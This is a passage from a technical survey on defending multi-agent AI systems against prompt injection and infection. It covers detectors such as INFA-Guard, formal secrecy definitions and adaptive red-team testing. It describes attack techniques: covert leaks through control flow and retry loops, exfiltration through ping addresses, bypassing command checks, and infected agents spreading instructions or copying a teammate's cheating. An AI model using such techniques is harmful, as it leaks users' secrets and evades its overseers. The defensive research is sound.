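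The attack results provide little evidence about how well the labels work, because almost no attacks succeeded without them. Two of the successes counted with checks on were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan, so the true rate may be zero. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used only weakly tests threats that are stored before they take effect. As with RTW-A, the main evidence for SPA is its design, but SPA's overhead is at least known.

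A less demanding option is to inspect each memory before the agent saves it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier checked for instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. An attacker who knew about the classifier could try to evade it with different wording, but rewording would not help against SPA.

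### Resets and revoked credentials

A reset deletes what the agent has stored so that it can't read the attack again from there, but this works only if the new state is clean. A recent backup may already contain the attack, so the company should keep a separate copy of each agent's approved configuration. Clearing one agent's memory doesn't remove the infected files it has shared. In the simulations of personal assistants, an outbreak could pause for more than 20 time steps and then resume because those files were still in use.

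Revoking credentials interrupts the action step. The agent may still have the harmful instruction, but it can no longer use the accounts the instruction needs. Revocation also locks out an attacker who has copied the agent's access token, whereas resetting the agent would not. If the agent signs its messages, the company should also revoke the signing key so that other agents stop accepting messages signed with it.

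Wu and colleagues propose isolating affected agents, suspending their messages, revoking their permissions and resetting them, though they have not tested these steps. They add that the logs and the power to intervene should stay outside the agent's control. For the triage agent, the company could proceed in this order:

1. Block its outgoing messages and cancel any tool calls that are waiting to run.
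2. Revoke its access tokens and signing key.
3. Set aside every file, cache entry and request that it has written since it was last known to be clean.
4. Use the provenance records to find the agents that read them, and check those agents too.
5. Restart the triage agent from its approved configuration with new credentials.

The third and fourth steps would take much longer without provenance records, because someone would have to search for copies by hand and might miss those an agent had reworded.

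### Looking for infected agents as well as attackers

Provenance records show which agents read a harmful message, but not which of them acted on it. Many detectors for multi-agent systems look only for the original attacker. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that this misses agents the attacker has already persuaded, which go on persuading others after the attacker has gone.

INFA-Guard monitors groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. After each round, a neural network examines what each agent said, how its answers have changed and which agents it exchanges messages with. It then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and, separately, the probability that it is infected. The system also assumes that every infected agent has a harmful neighbour. If an agent looks infected but has no suspicious neighbours, the system either clears it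 or looks for the source among its neighbours.

INFA-Guard then replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. It leaves infected agents in place and uses another language model to correct their replies before they are sent. This table shows the share of agents that gave wrong or harmful responses after three rounds, with GPT-4o-mini running the agents. G-Safeguard is an older defence that cuts the connections of suspected attackers.

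| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading claims, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Misleading claims, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Misuse of tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard also worked in larger groups without retraining. With 50 agents, 9.2% gave wrong or harmful responses after three rounds, compared with 17.3% without a defence. It increased token use by only 7–9%. However, another defence, AgentSafe, did better against the tool attack when the agents ran on Qwen3-235B, reducing it to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

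INFA-Guard's design suits groups of interchangeable agents better than it suits the company's system. A copy of the coding agent can't do the triage agent's job, and giving that copy the coding agent's tools as well would be dangerous. INFA-Guard also needs labelled examples for training and at least one round of messages before it can detect anything. By then, an agent with real tools may have done the damage. Its assumption about neighbours also fails for mutations, where an agent starts to misbehave by itself. Such an agent has no harmful neighbour, so INFA-Guard might clear it or blame an innocent agent.

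### The cost to cooperation

Agents that distrust each other's messages are harder to infect, but they may also refuse reasonable requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in simulations of seven agents, one of which an attacker had compromised. It tested general safety instructions and "vaccines", which are false memories of safely handling a malicious message.

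Peigné and colleagues found that the defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions and made agents less likely to carry them out, but also tended to make agents cooperate less well. A company that adds such a defence should therefore check that its agents still accept unusual but legitimate requests.

Checking the work at the end may take less work than having every agent distrust the messages it receives. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* studied agents that pass programming work from one to the next, using two families of open-source models. Larger models followed malicious instructions more faithfully, so a single compromised agent did more damage when no agent corrected the work afterwards. Adding a light correction stage at the end helped the system recover. A final check suits code, which the last agent can test before release, but it can't undo earlier actions such as sending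 an email.

Cutting connections between agents also removes a way for them to correct each other, and the number of completed tasks may not reflect this loss. In Vaid's experiments, early warnings from honest teammates greatly reduced cheating, and some warned agents in the Mind Viruses study persuaded their infected partners to delete the payload. INFA-Guard's comparison with G-Safeguard also suggests that repairing agents can work better than disconnecting them, at least when the agents are interchangeable.

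Sealed start-up files, caps on sending and short-lived credentials should interfere little with the company's ordinary work, because its agents rarely need to exceed those limits. Strict label checks on everything in storage are harder to justify for the whole system, given how many tasks SPA could no longer complete. The company could reserve them for the coding agent, where a stored instruction could end up in a release.

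## Testing the design and judging what it guarantees

Once its labels, rules and limits are in place, the company will want to tell customers that no stranger can learn anything from its private repository. To check that claim, it needs an exact definition of a leak, because the same agent can count as leaking under one current definition but not under another. It also needs tests that a bad design would fail, and the attacks in the best-known benchmark are now too weak to expose bad designs.

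### Two definitions of secrecy

Non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, requires that secrets make no difference to anything the public can see. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the company's stored data, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if they agree on everything public, even if their secrets differ. Let run(d) be the state that the agent leaves behind when it starts from d. Non-interference requires:

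if d₁ ≈ d₂, then run(d₁) ≈ run(d₂)

A comment or email to an outsider counts as public data once the agent has sent it. The same formula covers integrity if ≈ means "agree on everything trusted". The trusted results must then stay the same whatever untrusted data an attacker chooses.

Costa and colleagues show that their labelled planning loop can enforce a weaker property, explicit secrecy. On each run the agent follows some path, a particular sequence of steps. Let g be the effect of that path on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires, for every path that the agent can take from d₁:

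if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

This applies the same path to both states, even if the agent would have taken a different path from d₂. It detects a step that copies a secret into a public comment, because the comment would change with the secret, but it misses leaks that occur when a secret determines which path the agent takes.

Suppose the triage agent runs this program when a stranger reports a bug:

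```
if private_fix_exists(212):
    close_issue(212)
else:
    ask_for_details(212)
```

The last two calls, one closing the issue and the other asking for details, contain nothing from the private repository. Each has the same effect whatever secrets the company holds, so each path satisfies explicit secrecy. But the stranger can see which call the program made, and learns from it whether the company has a fix. The program therefore violates non-interference through what Denning called an implicit flow.

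A policy engine may not catch this. In Costa and colleagues' basic planner, the model writes the issue number after reading the search result, so the number inherits the staff-only label and the permitted-readers rule can block the call. But in a program written in advance, the number is a public constant, and an engine that checks only the arguments will allow both calls.

Costa and colleagues deliberately accept the weaker property. They argue that enforcing non-interference would essentially mean forbidding any tool that may write public data once the agent has called a tool that may read secret data. The triage agent could never write to a public issue after searching the private repository, even to add a fixed thank-you comment. They also point out that the same compromise appears in TaintDroid, a system that tracks data in Android apps, and in several web browsers.

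In their paper on the LLMbda calculus, *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) write that "leaks through control can be made efficient". An agent that writes its own programs can put a branch inside a loop. If it takes one harmless public action when a bit of a key is 0 and another when it is 1, 128 repetitions reveal a 128-bit key without copying any of it. They found a leak of this kind in CaMeL, whose interpreter ran inside a retry loop that it did not track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, so each retry could reveal another bit.

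How much this matters depends on the length of the secret and on who controls how often the leak can be repeated. One closed issue reveals very little about ten thousand lines of unreleased code, but it completely reveals a yes-or-no secret. Strangers also control the number of issues. For the triage agent, explicit secrecy is therefore enough to protect the unreleased code but not the list of known bugs.

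### A proof of the stronger property

The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents. Like other systems, it labels every value. It also labels the conversation with the model and the current point in the program. The label on the current point depends on the data that decided which branch to take. In the example above, the test read staff-only data, so everything inside the two branches would be staff-only, and a check on the public issue would stop both calls.

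Language models give random replies, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of public outcomes instead of single outcomes. They proved that secrets can affect these probabilities only by influencing whether a run finishes. If two runs differ only in their secrets, the statistical distance between their public outcomes is at most the average of their chances of not finishing. For example, if those chances are 4% and 2%, the distance is at most 3%. A run stopped by a failed label check counts as unfinished, so the guarantee is weaker for a design whose checks often fail.

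The proof covers every program in the language, including code the model writes during the run. A program may endorse untrusted data, but Garby and colleagues proved that this can't weaken the secrecy guarantee. They wrote the proofs and the interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, so the theorems apply to the same code that calls the model.

Their test agent, Randori, tries each program on simulated data before running it on real data, so error messages from failed attempts reveal nothing about the real data. In AgentDojo's banking environment, with enforcement on and GPT-5.2 as the model, it completed 36 of 48 runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. This suggests that non-interference can be less restrictive than Costa and colleagues feared, though the test covers only one of AgentDojo's four environments. Some of Randori's success also comes from endorsements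 that the planning model writes into its own program. With Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 runs with endorsement and 30 without.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Non-interference also rejects some disclosures that the user wants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose owner has told it to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The assistant fails non-interference because the email it sends depends on her private data.

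Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor (his term for a policy engine), but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Let leaks(X) be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending agent X some input. An agent is relatively secure if:

leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference)

An injection that makes the assistant send the calendar adds nothing, because the attacker could have asked for a meeting. An injection that makes it send a password reset code does add something. Dongol compares the definitions on three cases:

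| What the agent does | Non-interference | Explicit secrecy | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the calendar, as its owner allows | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Sends a reset code because of an injection | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Sends "1" or "0", depending on private notes, because of an injection | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The last row is the implicit flow again. CaMeL-style tags allow both messages, since "1" and "0" are public constants.

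Relative security can be too permissive. Suppose an agent's job is to answer whether a secret equals the sender's guess. For any two secrets, some guess gets different answers, so an injection that reveals the whole secret counts as secure. Dongol defines a stricter version that rejects this case.

His main result is the fence theorem. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, then every plan is relatively secure. The theorem holds however the model interprets the text, as long as each injection makes a single call and when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. The attacker can see the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.

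Dongol also reached verdicts on 25 small agents. Several come in pairs that differ mainly in when or how the monitor applies a control:

| Control | Version that holds | Version that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the sending tool | Before the agent reads outside text | After it has read the text |
| A limit of one message | The plan has already sent its message | The injection sends its message first |
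| User approval | For one exact message | For the next message, whatever it contains |
| Giving a withdrawn tool back | In a fresh session | While the old email is still in the context |

Approving an exact message protects private data only if the attacker can't time the replies. If the injected message happens to match the approved one, it is sent a step early, and the attacker learns that the private data equals the reply. Refusals can also leak private information. An injection can call an internal tool that a private setting either allows or forbids, and an error message that names the refused tool reveals the setting.

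One test case is the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, in which an agent with unrestricted tools leaks private data. Removing the agent's pull request tool as soon as it reads an issue makes it secure, but would also block a pull request that the owner wanted. Relative security doesn't measure whether legitimate actions are blocked, so even a monitor that refuses every call satisfies it.

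The definitions, theorems and case studies are written in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which checked every proof. This shows that the theorems follow from the model of an agent, but a company still has to establish that its software matches the model. For example, it must ensure that no call can bypass the monitor and that a fresh session clears everything the language model retained from untrusted text, including long-term memory.

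The results also cover only part of the worked case. They exclude systems of several agents and attacks that do damage without leaking anything, such as a back door in the product. They also exclude agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because such an agent has no fixed plan for the reference to follow. The company could apply the fence theorem to a triage agent that writes its plan before opening the issue, but not to one that runs the ordinary agent loop.

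### What flow control does not stop

A design can satisfy non-interference and still let through false data. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of Garby and colleagues' 1,296 attacked runs, and both involved the same false document. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Blocking the attack would also have blocked the user's task, as happened when the researchers turned endorsement off. In the company's typed request, a stranger could similarly give the wrong version number and send the coding agent looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

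A trusted agent can also make mistakes with trusted data. It might close the wrong issue or merge a broken fix even though every label is correct. The permitted-readers rule still limits what such an agent can disclose, but it doesn't prevent damage to the product or keep agents from copying a teammate's cheating.

Every guarantee depends on correct labels. Garby and colleagues' theorem, for example, assumes that the developer labels each source properly and keeps a check on every sensitive tool.

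Costa and colleagues leave timing and the length of network packets outside their model. If the triage agent takes noticeably longer to answer when its private search finds a match, a stranger who times the replies may learn what was kept out of the comment. The company could release replies at fixed intervals, though this would slow every answer.

Faults in the policy engine are more ordinary. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer string. Zhou and colleagues report that in March 2026 Claude Code checked only the first part of a compound command against its list of forbidden commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an earlier attack in which Claude Code let the network tool "ping" run without approval. Ping looks up the address it receives, so an injection could send a secret to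 the attacker's server by including it in the address.

That paper also notes that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy expresses what the user wanted. The coding agents in the screenshot leaks exposed their companies' data by creating new public repositories, and no proof about the engine would reveal that a company had forgotten to forbid this.

### Why AgentDojo's attacks no longer separate designs

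When Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and Elba on AgentDojo's Slack environment, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 each resisted all 105 attacks with or without enforcement, so a design with a broken policy engine would also have received a perfect score.

The perfect score is limited evidence even about the models. As with the 720 failed attempts on Claude Code, attacks could still succeed at a low rate, and the 105 attacks tested here share only five goals.

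The benchmark's attacks are fixed pieces of text, and newer models have learned to resist them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that such tests became saturated in mid-2025. By autumn 2026, attacks written by people were nearly saturated too, with success rates below 1% on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then built an attacker from teams of agents that share notes and adjust their attempts to the target's responses. It could still reliably get models to follow instructions in tool output, including models that had looked robust in public tests.

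They also changed the attacker's goal. In AgentDojo the goal is usually harmful, so a model may refuse because it recognises the harm, even if it would follow a harmless instruction from the same source. In their 100 scenarios, the attacker instead asks for an unrelated, harmless tool call, such as recording a health measurement during a task about booking a tutor. A model passes only if it ignores the instruction. A series of calls that each look harmless can still cause harm together.

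Fixed attacks make defences, as well as models, look more secure than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with attacks that a language model revised after each attempt. The attacker learned only whether an attempt had worked. PIGuard, a filter for injected text, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the revised attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that had almost entirely stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent, which restricts tool calls, remained effective against the revised ones. This is consistent with the case for controls outside the model, though the paper also found that most defences either were insecure or prevented the agent from completing many tasks.

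Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content required. A test set of precise requests would therefore underestimate the danger to a triage agent whose usual instruction is "deal with the new issues".

AgentDojo is still useful for measuring how many tasks a design can complete, and its Slack tasks clearly showed what Elba's policies cost.

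### Tests that can still fail

The company should give the testers who attack its system the labels, the rules and the permitted values of the typed request, because real attackers can read documentation, try the product and learn from refusals. The testers should be able to revise their attacks after each attempt, and the company should report how many attempts they had. According to Kurakin and colleagues, researchers in an earlier study of twelve published defences adapted their attacks and raised the success rate from almost nothing to over 90%. The six-agent test of message signing and boundary checks did not include adapted attacks.

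A separate test should assume that the model is already hostile. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a design should be secure whichever model runs inside it, and that the model may attack the policy engine as well as misuse its tools. Zhou and colleagues applied part of this idea by making subagents follow every injection. This revealed a difference between runs with and without enforcement that did not appear under AgentDojo's own attacks.

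The company can also replace the triage agent's model with a script that requests whatever tool calls the tester chooses. With no model to run, this costs almost nothing. With 20 tools, two integrity labels and four groups of readers, a single call has only 160 combinations to test. The script should then try sequences of calls, malformed arguments, failed lookups and simultaneous calls, which often expose faults in an engine.

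The same script can test for implicit flows. Dongol points out that each of his disproofs is also a concrete test, consisting of two secrets, one attacker input and the observation that tells them apart. For the triage agent, the test would work like this:

1. Make two copies of the system that differ only in the private repository. One contains a fix for the reported bug and the other doesn't.
2. Put the same issue in both copies.
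3. Let the script read the repository and try to signal what it found, using only calls that the engine allows.
4. Compare everything an outsider could see, including comments, closed issues, error messages and reply times.

Any difference that the company did not intend is a leak. If the system discloses some things by design, the tester can repeat the comparison with a script that follows the plan and ignores the issue, as Dongol's reference agent does.

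Tests of single agents will miss failures at the handover. To test the chain, the company can put a unique, harmless marker in a public issue and have the script copy it into every field that the triage agent controls. The coding agent then runs normally. If the marker appears in the coding agent's prompt, untrusted free text has reached that agent, even if its model ignored the text. The tester should also search the shared cache, the logs and the pull requests, then restart both agents and search again. In a final run, scripts replace both models to find out what two compromised agents can do together.

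Each test also needs a run with enforcement off, because zero successful attacks means little if none would have succeeded anyway. Garby and colleagues also separate the attacks that planning in advance defeats from those that test the label checks. In 97 of their 144 pairs of task and attack, the planned program would never have contained the call the attacker needed, so only the other 47 tested the labels. Randori resisted all 47 with two of its three models, which is consistent with a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

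### A report for the two agents

The table shows what the company might publish. The middle column contains real measurements of Elba, mostly from Zhou and colleagues' trials with subagents forced to obey injections. The last column contains invented figures to show the format, based on a hypothetical 600 attempts by a hostile script and 200 ordinary issues.

| Measure | Elba (measured) | Company's agents (invented) |
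|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, enforcement on | 735 of 735 on every model | 600 of 600 |
| Attacks stopped, enforcement off | 425–621 of 735 | 230 of 600 |
| Tasks completed, enforcement on | 294–351 of 735, under attack | 158 of 200 |
| Tasks completed, enforcement off | 494–558 of 735, under attack | 181 of 200 |
| Wrongful blocks | Not reported | 19 harmless calls |
| User prompts | Not reported | 14, including 5 planted leaks, of which staff approved 1 |
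| Delay | About 3 times CaMeL's total running time on AgentDojo | 48 seconds per issue, up from 39 |
| Cost | Not reported for this test | $0.21 per issue, up from $0.17 |

Counting wrongful blocks requires somebody to review the blocked calls and decide which were harmless. The fall in completed tasks doesn't measure this, because an agent may find another way to finish after a block or may fail for an unrelated reason. The number of user prompts is also a poor measure of safety unless the company plants some bad requests among them. In the invented column, the one planted leak that staff approved is more worrying than anything in the rows on attacks, because the engine would have let it through.

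The company should treat a success by the hostile script differently from a success by an adaptive attacker. The engine is ordinary software, so a single forbidden call that gets through is a bug the company can reproduce and fix before release. An adaptive attacker's success rate is measured for one model, one attacker and a set number of attempts, so the report should state all three.

Both results go out of date. The company should rerun the script, which takes minutes, whenever a tool, label or rule changes. It should repeat the adaptive attacks when it changes its model, and also when attackers get access to better models, because every model Kurakin and colleagues tested became less resistant as the attacker grew more capable.
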